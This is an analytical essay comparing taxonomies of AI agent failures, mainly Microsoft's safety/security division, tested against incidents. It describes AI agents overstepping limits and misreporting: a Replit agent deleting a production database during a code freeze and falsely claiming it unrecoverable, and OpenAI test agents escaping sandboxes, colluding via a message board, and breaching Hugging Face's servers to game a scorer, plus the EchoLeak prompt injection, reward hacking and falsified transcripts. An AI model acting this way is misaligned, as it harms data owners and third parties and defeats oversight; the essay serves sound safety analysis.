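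"Very high frequency" is imprecise, however, and the post does not give the number of tests or the number of systems that had an approval step. Most of the novel security failures also require several agents working together, so they had little chance to occur if most of the systems the team attacked had only one agent.

Data from outside the red team roughly supports this. Over 90 days, Microsoft recorded attacks on AI systems running on Azure, its cloud service. According to Mondaq, 52% of the activity involved malicious links inserted through the output of models and tools, 16% attempts to get round safety restrictions, 12% abuse of tools and agents, and 10% abuse of identities and credentials. These categories don't match the taxonomy's entries, and the figures don't separate successful attacks from failed ones. Still, attackers seem to rely mainly on methods that also work against AI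 systems other than agents.

That may change as more agents deal with each other. Microsoft Research tested an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted in forums, sent messages and traded. In one test, one malicious message passed through all six agents in the group and extracted private data from each. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and triggered more than 100 language model calls, which the agents' owners paid for. In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against a second. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence.

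The researchers name an older counterpart for each attack, such as the computer worm for the self-spreading message. They also report that nobody could reproduce any of the attacks by testing an agent alone. A company that tested its agents one by one would have missed them, which is a good reason to keep a separate label for failures between agents, even those with older counterparts.

Better models may not solve this. In an earlier simulation of an online marketplace, Microsoft found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection attacks that worked on smaller models. In the larger networks, even GPT-5 struggled. The models and attacks were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network, but it suggests that a model that passes a test in one setting may still fail in another.

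### Attacks and accidents

One reason the safety side did not grow may be that a red team's main job is to imitate attackers, so a year of its work would produce a list of attacks even if accidents were more common. But Microsoft's team also poses as ordinary users, and SC Media reported that by January 2025 it was paying increasing attention to safety and responsibility alongside traditional security. The team may have found accidents in the following year, but the post does not mention any.

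A red team attacks a product for a limited time, so it would see little of some safety failures, whatever its methods. A finance department takes years to forget how to do its accounts, and people grow attached to an agent through repeated contact. Bias of the kind that Lukk measured appears only in statistics on hundreds of cases.

Some reported failures do not require an attacker. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) cites industry reports and security advisories on agents that deleted critical data, failed to stop processes, or invented values to send to other programs. Such failures caused economic losses and security vulnerabilities.

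The safety list may also have stayed the same because it was already broad enough. Deleted data, for example, fits two of the 2025 safety entries. If so, the red team should have been able to report how often those entries came up, as it did for approval steps and prompt injection. Without those frequencies, the lack of new safety entries is weak evidence of how common safety failures are.

In October 2026, The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* quoted Hayete Gallot, the executive vice president in charge of Microsoft's security business, as writing that agents will collude to reach their objectives "without needing to be compromised". She was announcing products for containing such agents, so she had a commercial reason to stress the risk. Such collusion would still be a novel failure by the 2025 definition, because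 it takes more than one agent, but none of the 27 original entries or the seven additions describes it.

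## Real incidents that fit both categories

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. No outsider had compromised the agents. Two simpler incidents from 2025 help show why the break-in is hard to classify.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a worker's emails and documents. In June 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security described a flaw in it that they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). An outsider could email a worker instructions meant for Copilot. If the worker later asked a question and Copilot consulted that email, Copilot could pass internal information to the outsider without the worker clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

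EchoLeak is easy to classify. An attacker would cause the failure, and it would harm the customer, who would lose confidentiality, and anyone whose details were in the documents. The closest entry is indirect prompt injection (XPIA), which is listed under security. Bryan and colleagues illustrate it with almost the same attack, in which a document tells an agent to send all documents to an outsider.

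EchoLeak is a security failure under both the attacker rule and the loss rule. This holds whether or not "the agentic AI system" includes the customer's documents, because the outsider redirects the assistant as well as obtaining the data.

Microsoft defines a security failure by the loss that results, and EchoLeak apparently caused none outside the researchers' own tests, so strictly speaking it was a vulnerability rather than a failure. Engineers who use the taxonomy for planning can still classify EchoLeak by the loss it could have caused, but a company counting its actual failures should leave it out.

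### The deleted database on Replit

Replit is a service on which people build software by giving instructions to an AI agent. In July 2025, its agent deleted a production database, the kind that a live application depends on. According to Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the agent did this during an explicit code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and after being told repeatedly not to make changes. The agent then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed.

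No attacker was involved. The agent was able to delete the database, so the freeze evidently relied on instructions rather than a technical block. The incident therefore had at least two causes: the agent disregarded its instructions, and the setup allowed the deletion.

The database owner lost the integrity and availability of the data, and was also the person harmed. The false report could have prolonged the loss, since an owner who believes the data is gone for good has no reason to try restoring it.

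Cisco classes the incident as excessive agency, because the agent exceeded its authority "without an attacker or exploit". Microsoft has an entry with the same name under security. It fits what the agent did but not the reason, since that entry concerns agents with too little direction, and this one had clear orders. Three safety entries each fit part of the incident:

- Prioritization leading to user safety issues. The outcome matches Microsoft's emptied database, but Cisco does not report what the Replit agent was trying to achieve.
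- Misinterpretation of instructions. The outcome resembles Microsoft's deleted table, but repeated orders to change nothing are much harder to misread than "get rid of it".
- Hallucinations. This covers the false report about recovery, but not the deletion.

Under Microsoft's definitions, the incident is a safety failure, and it is also a security failure if the database counts as part of the agentic system. The attacker rule also makes it a safety failure. But an engineer who looked for the entry that best describes the agent's behaviour would choose excessive agency and file the incident under security.

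### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the agents without some of the safeguards in its public products, so the results would show the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had not intended the agents to contact each other or use the open internet.

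OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents turned an internal service for downloading software into a message board and also used it to reach the internet. From there they got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI writes that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

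The agents were trying to pass tests that were often impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of these agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it and hoped that Hugging Face's servers would hold clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer, so the break-in could not have improved their results.

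Several organisations and users lost something, according to OpenAI's technical report:

| Whose system | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | The agents' activity put the software service out of action on 4 July. Agents also gained administrator access and reached stored secrets. |
| Hugging Face | Agents ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. |
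| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | Agents took over one application and used it as a base. |
| A user of another company, which OpenAI does not name | Agents stored files and stolen credentials in the user's account. |

The incident therefore involved losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. It did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with the public models or datasets on its site. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

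### Whose loss counts

Microsoft defines a security failure as a loss to "the agentic AI system". Hugging Face's servers were not part of that system, so the break-in meets the definition only because the agents also damaged OpenAI's own research systems.

If the agents had reached Hugging Face without damaging anything at OpenAI, Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion, but on the wider reading of Microsoft's definition it would be only a safety failure. Even the safety definition fits a little loosely, because Hugging Face was not a user of the agents and the harm has to count as harm to "society at large".

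Even if only the agents count as the system, part of the incident is a security failure, because the agents changed one another's aims. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. This is close to Microsoft's example of a security failure, except that another agent, rather than a threat actor, altered the system's intent.

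Five entries come close to describing the incident, and four of them are security entries:

| Entry | Category | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient isolation | Security | Agents reached systems outside their intended scope | Microsoft's scenario has a threat actor |
| Excessive agency | Security | Agents did far more than anyone expected | The task instructions were specific about the method to use |
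| XPIA | Security | Agents followed instructions that they found on the message board | The instructions came from other agents |
| Resource exhaustion | Security | Agents' activity put the software service out of action | The entry requires a threat actor |
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Safety | Agents put their objective ahead of other systems' safety | The entry does not cover agents working together |

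The prioritization entry explains why the agents left the sandbox, and insufficient isolation explains how they could. An engineer needs to address both, because agents in a stronger sandbox would still look for another way out, and better-behaved agents could still leave a weak one by accident. OpenAI's technical report likewise has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend).

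One of the eight effects Microsoft lists, impact outside the intended environment, describes the break-in better than any failure entry does. But the taxonomy doesn't link this effect to any failure that causes it.

### Can an agent be a threat actor?

Under the attacker rule, the break-in's classification depends on whether the agents count as attackers. Threat actors are normally people, but the agents were neither people nor tools that someone else was using, so it is more useful to ask whether they acted deliberately.

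Early accounts suggested that the models meant no harm. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that they had no malicious intent and were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its technical account of the incident, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating.

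Evidence published a month later contradicts that suggestion. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Agents often wrote that the activity was outside their task, and the investigators found none that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because the task was impossible and "peers" were doing it too. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew soon joined in.

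A few agents refused. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent tried to alert a human. They often wrote about getting past automated security checks but rarely about hiding from people.

This evidence has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues checked only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents recognised the activity as unintended. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They found that the model made some errors, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. The agents' own statements are still fairly direct evidence, and OpenAI published similar ones.

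The agents in the Hugging Face incident seem to have acted deliberately but without malice, much as a student might break into an examiner's office to read the marking scheme without wishing the examiner harm. The incident would be a safety failure under a rule based on malice and a security failure under a rule based on intention.

Hugging Face could not apply either rule at first. It had identified the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, but it did not yet know which model was involved, and it could not see the agents' instructions or tell whether a person was directing them. Its statement of 16 July referred to an "attacker" and an "adversary", and the company reported the incident to law enforcement, as it might have done with any other intrusion.

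### Agents as insider threats

An insider threat is somebody with legitimate access to an organisation who uses that access in a way that damages it, on purpose or by accident. OpenAI's agents resemble insiders in that OpenAI had given them a shared login for the software service. In May they used it to set up their first message board, without exploiting any vulnerability. They later used weaknesses in the service to gain more access.

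The agents also responded to obstacles as attackers do, by looking for another route, whereas a faulty script would have stopped or failed. OpenAI blocked the routes they had been using on 5 and 6 July, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to communicate and to reach the internet.

The defences against insiders would have helped too. Bryan and colleagues recommend that each agent have its own identity and permissions, so that its owner can limit what it does and trace its actions, which is harder with a shared login. OpenAI also found that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running on these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. This finding relies on hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

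The main argument against treating agents as insiders is that their behaviour depends so much on how a company sets them up. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A new job description would rarely change a dishonest employee that much. The result suggests that the test conditions caused much of the behaviour, though the figure comes from OpenAI's own test, and even a rare tendency matters when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

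Training also contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unlike an employee who steals, the agents got their motive partly from OpenAI, which trained it into them by accident. If the company treated the agents only as intruders, it might improve its security and leave the training unchanged.

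Punishing individual agents would probably do little to deter a group like this. The prospect of dismissal or prosecution keeps many employees honest, but some of these agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others. One agent with a large remaining budget ended its run early after others urged it to sacrifice itself.

The insider comparison is therefore more useful for designing defences than for explaining the failure. A company should assume that a capable agent may try to bypass its controls, whatever the agent's motives. To understand why an agent tried, the company has to examine its tasks, training and instructions.

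A reasonable test for whether an agent counts as a threat actor is whether it knowingly worked around a control. OpenAI's agents did, so the attacker rule would make the break-in a security failure. The Replit agent disobeyed its instructions, but in Cisco's account it did not bypass any technical barrier, so it would not count as a threat actor and the deletion would remain a safety failure under that rule.

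Investigators can apply this test by looking for behaviour in an agent's records, without deciding whether a machine can be malicious. But the records have to be reliable, and agents had falsified actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. The falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot, and the reviewers could not be sure they had found them all.

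## Whether the division is principled, and what other schemes do instead

Every classification has awkward cases, so a few deleted tables don't prove that Microsoft's is bad. But researchers have been sorting security flaws since the 1970s, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect from a good scheme.

### What a sound classification needs

Imagine a shop that sorts returned goods into two boxes, "broken" and "bought online". A broken kettle that somebody bought online belongs in both boxes, and a working kettle from the shop's own shelves belongs in neither. The shop has mixed up two questions, what is wrong with the goods and where the customer bought them. A sound classification avoids this and has a few other virtues:

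- One basis of division. All the categories answer the same question.
- No overlaps. Each case fits only one category.
- No gaps. Each case fits at least one.
- Repeatable results. Two people who sort the same case separately put it in the same place.
- Usefulness. The categories help with whatever the sorting is for. A shop that wants to know which supplier makes bad kettles has to sort by supplier, however tidy its boxes are.

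*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) documents 50 flaws found in real systems. It counts a flaw as a security flaw if it can lead to denial of service or to the unauthorised disclosure, destruction or modification of data. This is close to Microsoft's criterion for a security failure, the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but the paper uses it only to decide which flaws to include. It then classifies each flaw by how it got into the system, when it got in, and where in the system it is. A virus can be classed as malicious, introduced during operation and located in the operating system, because these labels don't exclude one another.

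They also make their categories mutually exclusive and exhaustive only "where feasible", and at the finer levels it often isn't. They tried to keep only categories that might help somebody find or prevent flaws. In their view, every taxonomy contains a theory of the things it sorts, because its designer has to decide which differences are worth recording.

Landwehr and colleagues had trouble classifying flaws by intent. An engineer may deliberately build in a way to debug a system remotely, and an intruder may later use it to get in. They class such flaws as intentional but not malicious. They were more confident about Trojan horses, programs that appear to offer a useful service but misuse the rights of whoever runs them, and joked that nobody was likely to create one by accident. An agent that deletes its user's table because it misread a request comes fairly close to an accidental Trojan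 horse, because it offers a useful service but uses its user's rights in a way the user never intended.

*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats an objection to this scheme by Howard, who argued that a virus is not a flaw, and that the flaw is whatever defect in the system let the virus in. Microsoft's list is open to the same objection, because it includes both "Incorrect permissions", a weakness, and "Agent impersonation", an attack that exploits one.

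### The argument against Microsoft's division

The case against dividing agent failures into safety and security, as Microsoft defines the two, has three steps:

1. The definitions have different bases, loss for security and mainly harm for safety.
2. A failure can therefore meet both definitions.
3. Bryan and colleagues nevertheless place every entry under one heading, so they must be choosing between the headings by some rule that they don't state.

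All three steps seem correct, but a defender of the taxonomy has something to say about each.

Having two bases is harmless if people treat them as two questions. Landwehr and colleagues have three, and nobody gets confused, because each flaw receives an answer to every one. Bryan and colleagues do the same when they ask whether a failure is novel as well as whether it is a safety or a security failure. The trouble is that "safety or security?" looks like one question with two possible answers. Asked separately, "Did the system lose something?" and "Did it harm people or break the rules for responsible AI?" allow four results:

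| | Harm to people, or a breach of responsible AI | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| **The system loses confidentiality, integrity or availability** | An attacker stops a pharmacy's agent, and a patient goes without insulin | An assistant leaks internal code |
| **The system loses nothing** | A scheduling agent gives staff outside the US worse hours | An agent takes twice as many steps as it needed |

Few failures fall outside both the safety and security categories, because Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard includes reliability. An agent's failure might therefore count as a safety failure if it wasted enough of the user's time or money. The taxonomy's 27 entries leave more gaps than the two categories do. For example, they don't cover agents that collude without outside interference.

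A defender can also reply that overlapping categories are perfectly respectable. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure, on the grounds that its causes often interact. Researchers can learn something from such labels, too. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) compared groups of small language models before and after a new kind of training, and had another model mark the failures in each conversation using an existing taxonomy with three broad categories:

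| Category | Conversations marked before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Coordination between agents | 67.8% | 62.0% |
| Verification or ending the task | 58.8% | 53.5% |

The first column adds up to almost 215%, so the average conversation failed in about two categories. The table still shows that coordination failures fell after the training and design failures did not change. If the researchers had allowed only one label per conversation, many coordination failures would have gone uncounted because the same conversations also had design failures.

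This is a good defence of overlap, but Microsoft's table doesn't allow any, since each of its 27 entries appears only once. When a flaw belonged in two places, Landwehr and colleagues counted it in one and printed the other in brackets. Microsoft could do the same for, say, the leaked document in the entry on uninformed consent by adding a few words.

The unstated rule, which asks whether a threat actor was involved, is harder to defend, although it predicts 25 of Microsoft's 27 placements. Security staff are used to looking for an attacker, so most of them would probably find the table unsurprising, and easily recognised categories are useful. However, nobody seems to have asked them, and the paper's definition would lead a careful reader to a different division. The unstated rule also doesn't help with new kinds of cases, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, where it was unclear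 whether an agent could be the attacker.

### What the taxonomy is for

The strongest defence of the division is based on the taxonomy's purpose. Microsoft describes the original aim as a "shared vocabulary" for threats that did not fit existing frameworks, and calls the 2026 revision "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It advises engineers to ask of each failure whether it could happen in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a control that would catch or prevent it. The headings hardly matter to an engineer who works through the whole list this way, because they would still reach excessive agency if it were listed under safety instead of security.

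The headings matter more to people who use only part of the list. A security team that tested only for the 16 security entries would check whether an agent could dismiss an employee without asking, because Microsoft lists excessive agency under security. It would not check whether the agent could delete a table after misreading a request.

Microsoft also intends the taxonomy for more than threat modelling. The launch post, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), recommends it to engineers, to security and safety professionals who probe systems before launch, and to people in governance and risk who want an overview. People in governance and risk often have to count failures and compare them over time, so they need to know which category each failure belongs to. Even the revision includes a kind of checklist, since Microsoft wants readers to treat four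 of the seven new failures as "mandatory test classes" for any agent that touches production data or outside systems.

The argument succeeds against the two definitions but is much weaker against the table. Landwehr and colleagues' remark about hidden theories fits quite well here. Microsoft's definitions imply that the division depends on losses, while its placements imply that it depends on attackers. Either would do as a basis, and the easiest repair would be to state the second one and move excessive agency and loss of data provenance to safety.

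### Whether people would agree

Experiments can show whether a scheme gives repeatable results. Usually, several people label the same cases separately, and researchers compare their labels using kappa, a statistic that measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

Suppose two engineers each sort Microsoft's 27 entries, and each puts 16 under security and 11 under safety. If they sorted at random, they would still agree about 52% of the time, because (16/27)² + (11/27)² is about 0.52. Kappa takes the agreement they reach above that level and divides it by the most they could have reached:

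kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the engineers agreed on 24 of the 27 entries, or 89%, kappa would be about 0.77.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of MAST, the paper's taxonomy of how groups of agents fail at their tasks. The percentages above use this taxonomy, which has 14 failure modes in three categories. Six experts took part in the work, which drew on 150 traces, the records of what the agents wrote and did. Three annotators then labelled five traces in each of three rounds, and the researchers revised the definitions between rounds. Kappa reached 0.88, and it was 0.79 on multi-agent systems not used to build the taxonomy. A language model set up to do the labelling reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human experts.

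Both figures are high, but 0.79 is more informative. The annotators who reached 0.88 had helped settle the definitions, using only 15 traces, so some of their agreement may have come from a shared understanding that was never written down. The drop to 0.79 on unfamiliar systems is fairly small, which suggests that the written definitions captured most of that understanding. Cemri and colleagues were testing labels for failed teamwork, so their results show that people can agree about agent failures in principle but provide no evidence about safety and security.

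Even experts can disagree when they classify agent behavior. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert annotators labeled conversations between agents, and their kappa was only 0.398 on whether the agents had properly grounded what they told each other. If two engineers sorting Microsoft's 27 entries had the same level of agreement, they would disagree about roughly eight of them.

A reliable scheme can also have gaps. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to fit three of its own cases into MAST. Two fit easily. In the third, agents seeking a consensus settled around a midpoint. This case did not map "cleanly to a single MAST entry", so the researchers chose the nearest one.

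Bryan and colleagues do not report testing whether different people classify the same failure the same way under Microsoft's taxonomy. They describe experts reviewing and refining the list, but people can approve a list together and still disagree when they apply it separately. A simple test would be to give the scenarios, without their headings, to engineers who have not read the paper. Half could sort them using Microsoft's definitions of safety and security failures, and half by asking whether anyone in the scenario was trying to cause trouble.

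The second group would probably agree more with one another and come closer to Microsoft's table. Sorting the entries by the attacker rule matches the table with a kappa of about 0.85. If the system includes the data its agents handle, sorting by Microsoft's own definition of security reaches at most 0.76, with every doubtful case decided in its favour. If the system includes only the agents, the definition can do as well as the attacker rule.

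Cisco, which makes network equipment and security products, changed its own scheme partly because one of its distinctions was hard to apply. The first version separated prompt injection from jailbreaks, and Cisco expects that five researchers classifying the hardest attacks would give different answers. Software trained to detect attacks then has to learn from inconsistent labels. Cisco merged the two categories at the top level and kept the useful differences, such as where the malicious input came from, at lower levels. It gives no agreement figures for either version, but it makes sense to merge categories that people can't reliably tell apart and record the details within the merged category.

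### Cisco: an outside push or the agent's own doing

The first version of Cisco's scheme has separate lists for security and safety. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on their availability and damage to their integrity. They define AI safety as helping AI systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. The security list has 19 attacker objectives, with 40 techniques and 112 more detailed variants under them. The safety list has 25 kinds of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice.

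The two lists classify different aspects of an event, so one event can take a label from each. If somebody uses a jailbreak to get hate speech out of a chatbot, the jailbreak goes on the first list and the hate speech on the second. Chang and colleagues recommend testing such combinations, for example by trying every kind of jailbreak with every kind of harmful content. Microsoft's table doesn't point testers to these combinations, because it puts each failure in only one place.

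What the first version gave up was the accident. Its objectives belong to attackers and its safety categories describe what a system produces, so an agent that deletes a database on its own initiative appears in neither. The second version, which followed nine months later, adds "Agentic Autonomy Failures", a group for agents that go wrong without an identifiable instruction from outside. There are three kinds:

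- Excessive agency: the agent acts beyond its authority, for example by skipping an approval it should have waited for.
- Goal drift: the agent swaps its goal for another, adds work that nobody authorised, or gradually stops observing its limits.
- Reward hacking: the agent makes itself look successful, for example by gaming the measure that its owners use to judge it.

Cisco calls it goal hijacking when something from outside gives an agent a new direction. This is close to the attacker rule, but the outside influence can be a user, an attacker, a poisoned document or a tool's response, and Cisco does not say that it has to be malicious. A user who innocently redirects an agent could therefore end up in the same class as a hacker. The advantage is that nobody has to work out what the person intended. Cisco draws the line here because the controls that stop an agent from drifting differ from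 those that stop somebody from redirecting it.

Cisco has also written detailed rules for difficult cases, which it calls constitutions. It treats an agent that strays briefly and then corrects itself differently from one that carries on towards harm, and stopping because the user stepped in does not count as self-correction. If somebody fully restores what an agent deleted, the label for the outcome may be removed, but the record that the agent exceeded its authority stays. Microsoft's paper has no rules this specific. Cisco wants a language model to apply its rules because no human annotator could keep them all in mind. This would make the labels more consistent, but if the model misinterpreted a rule, it would repeat the mistake wherever that rule applied.

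### NVIDIA: safety as the umbrella

*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, accepts that the two categories overlap. It defines safety as preventing unacceptable outcomes for people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". It defines security more narrowly, as protecting the system against adversaries, which covers Microsoft's three properties plus authenticity and non-repudiation. Security failures often cause safety harms, but people can also be harmed without any security failure. For example, an agent that follows a hidden instruction to transfer a user's money to a stranger has both a safety and a security problem, while a CV-sorting agent that rejects applicants from a minority group has only a safety problem.

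This arrangement removes the contradiction in Microsoft's taxonomy, because nobody needs to choose between the two words. But it makes "safety" very broad, and Ghosh and colleagues don't always keep to their narrow meaning of "security". Their examples of lost availability include an agent stuck in an endless loop, which can happen without an adversary. In another example, an agent that contacts suppliers poses as a human without permission. They call this an authorisation failure and a security risk, though nobody has attacked the agent. They promise early on to use their definitions consistently, but a few pages later they say they will use the two terms interchangeably.

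Ghosh and colleagues then sort the risks differently, by severity and by the part of the system where they arise. This helps in deciding what to test first, but the same risk can appear in more than one place. Agent deception, for example, is rated medium impact at the system level and high impact at the model level. Unsafe use of a legitimate tool, which would cover an agent deleting a database, is rated low impact, though the loss might be serious for the database's owner. Ghosh and colleagues do recommend considering blast radius, or how much damage a failure could do, when categorising risks, so a company could presumably raise the rating for an agent with access to important data.

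Ghosh and colleagues return to the division between security and safety in their experiments. They tested a research assistant that writes reports, and published 10,796 records of its runs in two parts, one for security and one for safety. The safety part also consists mostly of attacks, aimed at getting harmful content past the assistant's safeguards. So they divided the data by what the attack was trying to achieve. This differs from both Microsoft's stated division and its unstated one.

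### OWASP and Google DeepMind: other questions

OWASP's list of ten risks for agents does not separate safety from security. OWASP calls all ten security risks, but Microsoft, in its summary of the list, describes several that can occur without an attacker. Tool misuse can result from ambiguous instructions. Cascading failures begin with "a single fault", whatever its source. Rogue agents are agents "drifting or being compromised", which covers both sides of the line Cisco draws. An engineer can therefore look up an agent's misbehavior before knowing whether an attacker caused it.

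OWASP's list is narrower than Microsoft's taxonomy. None of its ten risks covers agents that divide work unfairly, users who become attached to an agent, or staff who forget how to do their jobs, all of which Microsoft includes. The list is meant to set priorities for people who secure software, so it shouldn't be expected to cover everything, but a company that used no other list would miss most of Microsoft's safety entries.

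Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to the risks of very capable AI divides them by who or what knew that harm would follow. In misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly does something its developers did not intend. A mistake is harm that the system causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Ghosh and colleagues cite this work in their own list of the ways an agent becomes unsafe, which includes misuse, misalignment, errors, and faults in how a company deployed the agent.

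This division usefully separates two kinds of agent failure that Microsoft's table groups together. An agent that deletes the wrong records because it misunderstood needs clearer instructions or better judgement, but one that understood and deleted them anyway needs a different fix. Telling the two apart requires finding out what the agent knew, and there is often little evidence beyond the text the model wrote while working. The division also leaves out what the victim lost, because the same four labels apply to a leak, a deletion and an injury.

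### Separate labels for separate questions

Another group of schemes follows Landwehr and colleagues and records several things about each case. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks gathered from published frameworks, labels each risk by cause and by domain. The causal labels record whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain is the subject matter, such as discrimination, misinformation, or privacy and security. Because intent has its own label, a risk can be listed under security without implying an attacker. However, the repository was built to compare risks described in publications, and anyone labeling a real incident would still have to decide what the agent intended.

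Banks have a similar habit in their records of operational risk, the risk of loss through failed processes, people or systems. Politano (2026), in *A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure*, applies it to agents by recording a cause, an event and an impact for each incident. A poisoned memory is a cause. The event might be that a customer service agent keeps recommending a competitor's product, and the impact would be lost revenue and perhaps customers who have bought the wrong thing. There are different rules for each layer:

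- An incident can have several causes. Politano takes his examples from OWASP's ten.
- It has only one primary event, so that nobody counts it twice.
- It can have many impacts, and the record should include every one that matters.

Politano's scheme handles overlap well, because it allows categories to overlap where that is informative and forbids it where it would make the totals wrong. It would also solve a problem with Microsoft's list, which counts the poisoned email assistant as both memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection, by treating those as two causes of one leak.

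Politano's scheme is supposed to classify events without reference to their causes, but it still separates two of them by whether an attacker was involved. An agent doing something that nobody authorised and an agent overstepping its limits look alike from outside, so he calls the event "Unauthorized Execution" if adversarial input redirected the agent and "Autonomous Policy Violation" if nobody manipulated it. This also fits poorly with his own conclusion that the risk is the unauthorised action, regardless of what triggered it. He treats leaks more consistently. Data that leaves the organisation's boundary is exfiltration and data that reaches the wrong person inside it is leakage, so anyone can tell which has happened without knowing why.

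### One deleted database in every scheme

Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze, and the case is a useful test for comparing the schemes. No attacker was involved, the agent had clear orders to change nothing, and the owner lost the data. The right-hand column shows what would change if the agent had deleted the data because of an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document. Cisco itself applied the second version of its scheme to the Replit case. The other placements are readings of each scheme's definitions.

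| Scheme | The agent deletes the database by itself | An attacker's hidden instruction makes it do so |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | Safety, and also security if the database is part of the system; the closest entry, excessive agency, is under security | Security: indirect prompt injection |
| Chang and colleagues (Cisco, first version) | No obvious place | Goal hijacking |
| Cisco, second version | Agentic autonomy failure: excessive agency | Goal hijacking |
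| Ghosh and colleagues | Safety: unsafe use of a tool | Security, and also safety: prompt injection and misuse of a tool |
| OWASP | Tool misuse or rogue agent | Agent goal hijack |
| Google DeepMind | Misalignment if the agent knew that it was disobeying, otherwise a mistake | Probably misuse |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Cause: AI, probably unintentional, after deployment. Domain: AI system safety and failures | Cause: human, intentional, after deployment. Domain: privacy and security |
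| Politano | Event: autonomous policy violation. Impact: lost data and the cost of recovering it | Event: unauthorised execution. Impact: the same |

The schemes differ on what safety means and whether to use the word, but nearly all of them classify a case differently when an attacker is involved. That lends some support to Microsoft's placements, though not to its definitions. The support is weaker than eight rows might suggest, because the designers read each other's work. Politano borrows his causes from OWASP, Ghosh and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, and members of Microsoft's red team reviewed the OWASP list.

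Some labels are the same in both columns, such as "after deployment" in the MIT repository. Of these, Politano's impact matters most to the owner of the database, because it records what the owner lost. Microsoft's eight effects could serve as a similar label, but Bryan and colleagues list effects only for the ten novel entries, and none of the eight is the loss of a user's data. If they added that effect and recorded effects for all 27 entries, a deletion would have the same description even when people disagreed about its category.

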